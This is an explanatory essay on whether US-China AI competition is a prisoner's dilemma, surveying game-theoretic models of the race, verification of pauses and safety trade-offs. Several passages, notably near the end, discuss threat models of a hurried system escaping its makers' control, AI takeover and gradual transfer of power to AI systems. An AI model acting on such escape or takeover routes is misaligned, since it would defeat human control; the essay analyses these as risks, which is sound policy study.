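# Is US-China AI competition a prisoner's dilemma? Game theory, national goals and demand at home

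## The question and the game theory needed to follow it

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians, executives and commentators often describe them as being in a race. They usually conclude that the United States cannot slow down, because China would keep going and win. Chinese leaders presumably reason the same way about the United States, so neither country can slow down, even if both would be safer if they did. People who know some game theory call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on what each country wants from AI and what drives it to build AI.

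The argument was discussed at length in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that capabilities were improving too fast for work on preventing harm to keep up. Within days, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, rejected any moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Johnson added that companies were free to slow themselves down. This seems inconsistent with his objection, since the US would lose the same edge if every American company slowed down voluntarily.

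Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI software to the US Defense Department, made a version of this case to Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. He said the military should have wide licence to use AI because China, Russia and Iran will build such products and use them against Americans anyway. Karp has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is common and policymakers in Washington take it seriously. In May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on AI hours before the ceremony because he feared it would weaken the US lead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

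The argument bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- US-China competition in AI is an arms race, like the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.
- The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back.
- The rival's progress is what drives each country's effort.

Two countries can face a prisoner's dilemma without an arms race, for example over fishing quotas. An arms race is not a prisoner's dilemma if both countries prefer it to disarmament. Both countries can also build AI at full speed because customers at home will pay for it, in which case a halt in one would do little to slow the other.

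### Four games from four outcomes

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, such as safety, money and prestige. For most purposes here, only the order of a player's payoffs matters, not their size.

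The players are the United States and China, and each has two choices. A country can race, developing AI as fast as it can, or restrain itself, going slower and putting more into safety. Real policy has many speeds, and a country doesn't decide as one person would, but two choices are enough to show the logic. For each country, the four possible outcomes are that it races alone, both restrain, both race, or it restrains alone.

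In a prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The grid below shows them scored from 4 to 1, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, so racing is its dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the other player does. The same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint.

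That result is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in this game, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to racing. The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed.

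Rank the same four outcomes differently and the game is a different one.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | I race alone | Both restrain | Both race | I restrain alone | Both race |
| Trust dilemma (stag hunt) | Both restrain | I race alone | Both race | I restrain alone | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | I race alone | Both restrain | I restrain alone | Both race | One races and the other restrains |
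| Deadlock | I race alone | Both race | Both restrain | I restrain alone | Both race |

(The trust dilemma and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random, which matters little here.)

The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, after a parable in Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter who is sure the others will stay also stays, so the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. A driver who knows the other will not swerve ought to swerve. So in chicken, if China is going to race whatever the United States does, the United States has a reason to hold back, which is the opposite of the familiar argument. In deadlock, both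 players race and neither has much to regret, since each prefers a joint race to a joint halt.

Each of these three games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in how a country ranks the outcomes. Swapping the two best outcomes gives a trust dilemma, which fits leaders who think racing alone is dangerous, for instance because a system built in a hurry might escape its makers' control. Swapping the two worst gives chicken, which fits leaders who think a two-sided race would end so badly that they would rather come second. Swapping the middle two gives deadlock, which fits leaders who value the benefits of AI, even in a race, more than the safety a joint slowdown would provide.

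How each country ranks the possible outcomes defines the game, so the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about payoffs. More reasoning about the logic of racing will not settle it. Two analysts can agree on what each country could do to the other and still disagree about the game, because one thinks advanced AI is more dangerous than the other does. The two countries may also rank the outcomes differently. One may be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other would happily stop if it could trust its rival to stop too.

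Public statements rarely contain a whole ranking. Johnson's remark about losing the edge implies only that, if China races, the United States does better by racing than by restraining. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust dilemma and deadlock, so it excludes only chicken. In a March 2026 speech, Johnson promised to "pave the way for American dominance" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). If dominance is the aim, racing alone is probably the best outcome, which would also rule out the trust dilemma. Whether the game is then a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock depends on whether Johnson would prefer a joint halt to a joint race, and his public remarks don't settle that. Reuters reported that Johnson opposed a transnational agency for AI but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another".

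Karp seems to rank the outcomes differently. Karp told Mathews that "very heavy" legal constraints would be right if Americans knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build AI products for war. Someone who would hold back if sure that the other side would too has the preferences of a trust dilemma. But Karp then says it is a fact that the adversaries will build. A player who believes this does best by building too, in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, which helps explain why people confuse the two. The remark is only about military uses, and Karp does not always talk this way. In an interview that Gizmodo quoted, Karp described a contest that either America or China will dominate, with "far fewer rights" for Americans if their country is not in the lead.

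*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's September 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as an instance of the American race story. Taken literally, the slogan describes a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That is not a prisoner's dilemma either, because no outcome can be better for both countries than another, so mutual restraint cannot benefit both. People who say both that the winner takes everything and that the two countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma are therefore describing two different games. The way to tell which one somebody has in mind is to ask whether a joint halt would leave both countries better off than a joint race, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a winner-takes-all contest.

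Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. The result that both sides race holds when they play once and cannot enforce promises. A treaty with penalties changes the payoffs, and so does repetition. If the game repeats, each player can threaten to answer a breach by racing in every later round. With the scores in the grid, a player who keeps to restraint then scores 3 every round, while a player who breaks out scores 4 once and 2 from then on. A player who values the next round at least half as much as the present one does at least as well by keeping to restraint.

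The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single round ends the game, and AI puts both conditions in doubt. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also take seriously the possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Amodei himself had objected earlier, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that without an enforcement mechanism there was no evident way to persuade them to stop. This worry about trust and verification applies as much in a trust dilemma as in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have defended the prisoner's dilemma view with a formal model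 of the race, published in 2025.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

In the study of international relations, an arms race is a build-up of military capability by rivals in which each side's effort responds to the other's. The response is the important part. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who began modelling arms races in the years between the world wars, put it in an equation:

rate at which A arms = *k* × (B's arms) − *a* × (A's arms) + *c*

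Here *k* measures how strongly country A reacts to country B's weapons, *a* measures how much the cost of A's existing weapons slows its buildup, and *c* covers every motive unrelated to B's arsenal. A second equation describes B, with the roles reversed. Even if *k* is close to zero, both countries can arm quickly for their own reasons, and this may look just like a race from outside. Applied to AI, the claim that the rival's progress drives each side means that *k* is large compared with *c*.

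Many scholars avoid calling AI competition an "arms race" for a different reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning it has uses across the whole economy, like electricity, rather than a single use, like a missile. Hatz cites only a couple of works for this agreement, so it is better described as a common view than a consensus. Still, the scholars in her sample think the nuclear comparison is worth making, so one would expect them to be the most willing to use the term.

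The objection matters for the payoffs. A new Chinese missile makes Americans less safe and does little else for anyone. A Chinese model that reads hospital scans helps Chinese patients without threatening Americans, and a company would have reason to build it even if the United States did not exist.

But the objection has limits. Hatz notes that scholars accept that an AI race could include an arms race in military applications. The same chips and models often serve both civilian and military users, so a civilian advance can add to military potential. If superintelligence did allow one country to dominate the rest, AI's harmless uses would do little to offset that danger. Rendall and colleagues fear an arms race for this reason, but they doubt that one is under way because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear race, and they find little public sign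 that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

They most fear a security dilemma between the two governments, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. John Herz, a political scientist, coined the term in 1950. The dilemma can arise even when neither state is aggressive, because each arms out of uncertainty about the other and can see the other's arms but not its motive. In the standard treatment, a 1978 article, Robert Jervis analysed the problem with both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. He argued that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. The second condition applies to AI because a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and a foreign government cannot tell from the model which use its owner intends.

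A proposal to slow down AI that an American presents as caution can look like a threat to a Chinese reader. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei and Johnson. They said both wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. The article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, because a state newspaper chooses which experts to cite.

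### The two countries, and some dates

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the American effort. China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also companies, but they work under a one-party state and have faced American limits on the chips they can buy. Who is ahead, and by how much, is a political question. Trump said in August 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*, while the experts in Qi's article said China was closing the gap. The two countries' strategies also differ, enough for Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* to put "race" in quotation marks.

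Rendall and colleagues cite two of the events below. They treat the 2024 commission report as part of the American race story, and the chip sales as a sign that policy does not always follow that story.

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.
- **July 2017:** China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
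- **November 2024:** A US congressional commission urges a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, a strong reasoning model whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI action plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
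- **December 2025:** Trump agrees to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with conditions.
- **September 2026:** Trump rejects a slowdown two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk ask for one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

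## The prisoner's dilemma model of the race, step by step

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also of RAND, uses it to model the race to AGI between two countries such as the United States and China. Despite its title, the paper's model produces a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize for being first is large enough compared with the risk of hurrying. Otherwise, it produces a trust dilemma.

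### The payoffs

Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which is faster because it takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI. Four numbers settle the rest:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that gets there first, counting both development and later use.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, which adopts AGI once its rival has built it.
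- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace is first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost of the extra risk that acceleration brings, such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

The cost *c* is an expected cost, so a *c* of 16 could mean a 10% chance of a loss of 160 or a 1% chance of a loss of 1,600. Abraham and colleagues don't assign numbers to *A*, *B*, *x* or *c*. The table uses invented numbers to show how the model works, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3.

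| Outcome for a country | Expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 35 |
| It stays at baseline alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |

Suppose first that the rival stays at baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*, or 80. The gain is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 0.2 × 80 = 16. Accelerating also adds risk, which lowers the country's own payoff by *c*, so it does better by accelerating if *c* is less than 16.

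If the rival accelerates, a country that does the same raises its chance of being first from 30% to 50%, which is again worth 16. But this time it incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates, so accelerating is the better choice whatever the size of *c*.

Putting the two cases together, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *c* at 10, accelerating beats restraint against either choice by the rival (66 against 60, and 50 against 34), so both countries accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. With *c* at 25, accelerating against a restrained rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 51. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium, and so is a joint race. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its ranking of outcomes is that of the trust dilemma. (The prose of their appendix mixes up which inequality makes racing dominant and which makes the result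 a dilemma, but the algebra is right.)

In the second game, restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the rival will also show restraint is above 16 divided by *c*. When *c* is 25, that threshold is 64%. An American president who thought there was a 50% chance of Chinese restraint would therefore do better to accelerate, despite preferring joint restraint to every other outcome.

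### What the four numbers assume

The threshold of 16 depends heavily on the inputs. If accelerating barely changes a country's chance of winning, say because *x* is 0.45, the threshold falls to 4. It also falls to 4 if the country that comes second gets 80 instead of 20. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if most of the prize goes to the winner and extra speed can decide who wins.

The model assumes part of the familiar argument. Joint restraint always beats a joint race by exactly *c*, so the countries cannot be in deadlock if *c* is positive. The model therefore gives no reason to reject the view that a fast two-sided race would be good for both countries because the benefits of AI would arrive sooner.

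The model also rules out chicken, because it assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among its limitations. If acceleration by one country lowered each country's payoff by 10, and acceleration by both lowered it by 30, the game would be chicken, with payoffs of 66 for racing alone, 60 for joint restraint, 34 for restraint alone and 30 for a joint race.

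Oddly, the model also subtracts *c* in full from both countries' payoffs even if the careful one reaches AGI first. This makes sense if the danger is a war brought on by the race, but less sense if it is a badly built system, because the careful country would have built the safer one. Suppose instead that *c* applies only when an accelerating country wins. Accelerating against a restrained rival is then the better choice as long as *c* is below about 23, which widens the range of *c* that produces a prisoner's dilemma. But if *c* is above about 53, restraint is better even against a rival that accelerates, so it becomes the dominant strategy. The claim that a country must always accelerate when its rival does therefore depends on how the risk works, and the RAND version makes the assumption most favourable to that claim.

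### Repeated play and the threat of retaliation

Countries can change pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also build a version with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. Both countries then collect an interim return from the AI they have so far, and play goes on. If AGI does arrive, they get the payoffs in the table above and the game ends. The interim return depends on what both are doing:

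| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Country at baseline** | *C* | *E* |
| **Country accelerates** | *F* | *D* |

On average there are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives, which is four rounds if *p* is 0.8 and nine if it is 0.9. The further off AGI is, the more these returns matter compared with the final prize.

In the simpler variant, each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if

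[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

The second bracket is the net gain from accelerating alone in the one-shot game, which is 6 when *c* is 10. If *p* is 0.9, that gain is spread over nine rounds, so restraint holds if a careful country earns at least 0.67 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. It is not clear why a careful country would earn more. If faster development means better products sooner, *F* is probably larger than *C*, and waiting for a distant AGI makes restraint harder to sustain.

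Retaliation helps more. Abraham and colleagues use the threat of answering a breach by racing ever after, which game theorists call a "grim trigger". Rearranged, their condition for restraint is

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a player loses by cheating and starting a permanent race. The right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival responds. It has a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in that round, and a different interim return if AGI doesn't.

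In the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 10, if we assume for simplicity that all four interim returns are equal, the condition becomes 10 > 16 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.375. So the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint unless AGI has a better than 62.5% chance of arriving in the next round. This requirement is surprisingly weak because the head start lasts only one round, while the extra danger lasts until AGI arrives.

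Interim returns can undo the agreement. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *C* is 10, *D* is 12 and *F* is 14, so both countries earn a little more each round when both race than when both hold back. The left side is now 2 and the right side is 4.8, so the agreement no longer holds. For a distant AGI, the condition reduces to whether *C* exceeds *D*, which depends largely on what customers and governments will pay for.

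Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had already found that the length of the race matters. They modelled a population of developers who copy whatever strategy does well. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safe and then copy what their opponent did last. In short races with a huge final prize, the unsafe developers took over unless unsafe work was very likely to end in a disaster or setback. In long races, where the returns along the way outweighed the prize, safe developers and those who reciprocated did better. The dilemma arose only in a middle range of risk, where developers would have been better off as a group if they were safe, but unsafe strategies still spread. In a short race where skipping safety made development 1.5 times as fast, that range ran from a 33% risk to a 78% risk.

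A "round" in the RAND model is in effect the time it takes to notice that a rival has sped up and to respond. If a project could stay secret for two years, the relevant probability is the chance that AGI arrives within two years. That chance is higher than it would be for a shorter round, so restraint is harder to sustain.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, keeps the prisoner's dilemma ranking and scores the outcomes 3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. Successful cheating gains a country 0.7 over the joint pause (3.2 less 2.5), while being caught lowers its score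 by 2.2 (3.2 less 1.0), so a 32% chance of timely detection (0.7 divided by 2.2) is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating.

As the pause goes on, cheating has to be detected sooner for detection to be timely. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the pause is worth to the countries paying for them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the exact dates matter little, but the mechanism would affect any pause that lets computing power keep growing. Even if a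 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three, and it is hard to imagine either government being comfortable with that.

The RAND model's account of repeated play draws on a 1986 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, and Fudenberg has recently worked on the same problem. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's capability moves further beyond what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. In a middle range, pacing is also an equilibrium: the leader stops at some distance beyond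 what safety research can handle until that research or its rival catches up. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. In the RAND model, by contrast, a joint race remains an equilibrium however high *c* is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although states care about more than profit. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release.

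### Countries that differ, and companies that decide

Abraham and colleagues state that the two countries in the model have the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. Relaxing this assumption changes the game. Suppose China expects to do nearly as well by adopting American AGI as by inventing its own, so that *B* is 80 for China but remains 20 for the United States. With *c* at 10, the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. China's payoffs are 90 for joint restraint, 84 for racing alone, 80 for a joint race and 76 for restraint alone. This is a trust dilemma, in which China would hold back if the United States did. But the United States does better by racing whatever China does, so China expects it to race and races too, and from outside this looks the same as a race between two countries that are both determined to win.

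The same thing happens if the countries have the same payoffs but disagree about the risk, with Washington putting *c* at 10 and Beijing at 25. A race starts if even one country's estimate is below the threshold. For stable restraint without penalties, both have to believe that *c* is above the threshold, and each has to know that the other believes it. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize common knowledge of the dangers and ways to verify what the other side is doing.

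There are reasons to take the example with *B* at 80 seriously. The model combines development, diffusion and adoption into a single payoff, but Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building the most advanced models while China may concentrate on spreading them through its economy. If so, the two countries have partly different goals, and a single payoff for finishing first doesn't describe either country's goal very well. In the extreme case where a country does better by letting its rival pay for the invention and then copying it, *B* exceeds *A* and neither country has a reason to hurry.

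The model doesn't treat companies as players. It assumes that governments choose the pace and their firms follow. This didn't describe the United States in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and the president refused. The assumption may be a fair simplification if the government's view usually prevails, but the model can't show whether it does.

Some of the other simplifications matter less for the choice between games. AGI might never arrive, or other countries might build it. The two governments might also move in turn, each having seen what the other did. Moving in turn would help a good deal in the trust dilemma, because the first country could choose restraint knowing that its rival would then prefer restraint too.

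### Safety margins and relative power

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally modelled how a race wears away safety long before RAND did. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when advanced AI was a distant prospect, and the competitors it had in mind were development teams. Each team is given a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, from zero (not bad at all) to one (as bad as a disaster).

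Suppose two teams have an enmity of one, skill can make as much difference as safety, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. With enmity still at one, if each of the two teams knows its own skill, or both know both teams' skills, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows its rival is close behind, gives up more safety.

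The trap resembles the prisoner's dilemma in that two hostile teams taking full precautions would each have a one-in-two chance of winning with a working AI, and by cutting safety they reduce that to one in four. It differs in that no single level of safety is best whatever the other team does. Each team cuts safety a little in response to the other's cuts, until neither gains by going further. This is perhaps a more realistic picture of how standards slip than a single choice between racing and restraint. The RAND model also shows when two countries would choose not to start racing, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues does not.

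*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between states that care about relative capability. In the model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Safety work slows capability gains, so each state cuts safety work to the minimum.

The formula makes racing the dominant strategy, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires that both countries end up worse off when both race than when both hold back. Suppose racing adds one unit of capability. If both countries race, each gains 1 − ψ compared with joint restraint. When ψ is below 1, both are better off racing, which is a game called deadlock. When ψ is exactly 1, the contest is zero-sum and neither gains or loses from a joint halt. The formula alone gives a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above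 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. Otherwise the dilemma has to come from the danger of misaligned AI, which Catalini and colleagues discuss at length but leave out of this formula.

Their idea does strengthen the RAND model when the two are combined. Suppose each country subtracts half of its rival's prize from its own. Coming first is then worth 90 and coming second −30, and the threshold for *c* rises from 16 to 24. If each country also subtracts half of its rival's losses in a catastrophe, the threshold rises to 48, and the trust dilemma with *c* at 25 turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. This second step requires leaders to take some comfort in a disaster at home because the rival is suffering it too. A few might, but 24 seems the more reasonable threshold for most.

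### The best case for the prisoner's dilemma

Tan (2025) makes a recent argument for racing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each country is deciding whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. If the AGI is misaligned, everyone suffers equally, whoever deployed it. The expected loss therefore lowers the payoffs for leading and following by the same amount, so however large it is, it gives a country no reason to let its rival go first.

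In an example with invented numbers, AGI is worth 60 to the winner and nothing to the loser, costs 10 to deploy, and has an even chance of causing a loss of 100 to both. A country that leads expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and a country that follows expects −50. Each country therefore does better to deploy, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of values for which this is true the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If each country also thinks it is the more careful developer, a larger potential catastrophe increases its incentive to go first.

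This is a good argument for racing against a rival who is certain to race, but it doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country deploys, both get roughly zero, which is better than −30. A country that could count on its rival to wait would wait too, so inside the suicide region the countries are in a trust dilemma. The same cancellation Tan uses removes *c* from the RAND model when the rival accelerates, and it holds there in both games. Tan acknowledges the difference in timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan takes the opponent's acceleration as given.

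The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is the better choice even against a rival that would hold back. The best argument that it is rests on how bad it would be to come second. If AGI gave its owner lasting military and economic dominance, *B* could be well below zero. With *B* at −100, the threshold rises from 16 to 40. If speed also largely decides who wins, so that the careful country has only a 10% chance, the threshold rises to 80. A government that believed both things should accelerate against a restrained rival even at an expected loss of up to four fifths of the value of winning. It wouldn't have to be reckless to reason this way, since it may think catastrophe unlikely.

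A newer RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports the more pessimistic view. It starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find the opposite effect for repeated play with a grim trigger, so repetition can't be relied on to produce cooperation. But Root also finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create room for cooperation. These are the risks that *c* represents, and most critiques of the prisoner's dilemma view, including the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that they are large enough to change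 the game.

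## Other games the race could be: trust, and a leader with a follower

In the RAND model, the race becomes a trust dilemma once hurrying is dangerous enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence already meets that condition. They start from two premises used by people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a government that believes both should want neither side to start.

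### Why a decisive weapon might be a reason to hold back

The first danger they describe is war. To be decisive against a nuclear power, a superintelligence would have to defeat that country's ability to retaliate. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a short article making the same case, describes China as having to choose between permanent subordination and military action.

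Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this and reject them all. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might build it in secret, but the construction, power use and supply chains would probably reveal the project. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. The late 1940s give some reason to doubt the prediction of war, though. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and knew the Soviet Union was trying to end it, but did not attack.

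The second danger is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm every other army could also overwhelm its makers. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is more likely if AI can give a decisive advantage, though they don't estimate how likely. If capabilities improved slowly, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead implies a sudden jump. That would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

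Their third danger is that even a well-controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own courts and voters as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to protect its democracy from China could lose it to those people instead. This should worry Americans more than Chinese leaders, who have less reason to object to concentrated power.

Katzke and Futerman say joint restraint could work even if verification were far from perfect, because it is so much better for both sides than a joint race. In their example, a country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table swaps the scores for racing alone and holding back alone. As printed, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.) With the corrected scores, a country should hold back if it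 thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds, and it would need to be more than 90% confident of Chinese restraint to hold back. Counting the risk of war would lower the confidence required, but a trust dilemma can evidently be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

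The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule for when the danger is large enough to change the game. If neither country builds superintelligence, both score zero. A country that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. Building is then a bad bet if

chance of catastrophe > value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

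How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this rule, but it can determine whether a country accelerates in the RAND model, because restraint means something different in each. RAND's baseline pace still ends in AGI, so a careful country may come second to a careful rival, and accelerating makes that less likely. In the forum post, joint restraint means that nobody builds the technology, so neither country can lose. Fear of losing is therefore a reason to race only if the rival is still working on the technology, even slowly.

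*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes both the costs and the benefits that advocates of racing assume. It lists five routes to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: war, AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. These routes rest on different assumptions, so doubting that AI would rebel is not enough to dismiss them all. The paper also questions whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. The two arguments weaken each other a little, because if AGI would not bring dominance, China has less reason to start a war over it. Still, both make it less attractive to race alone.

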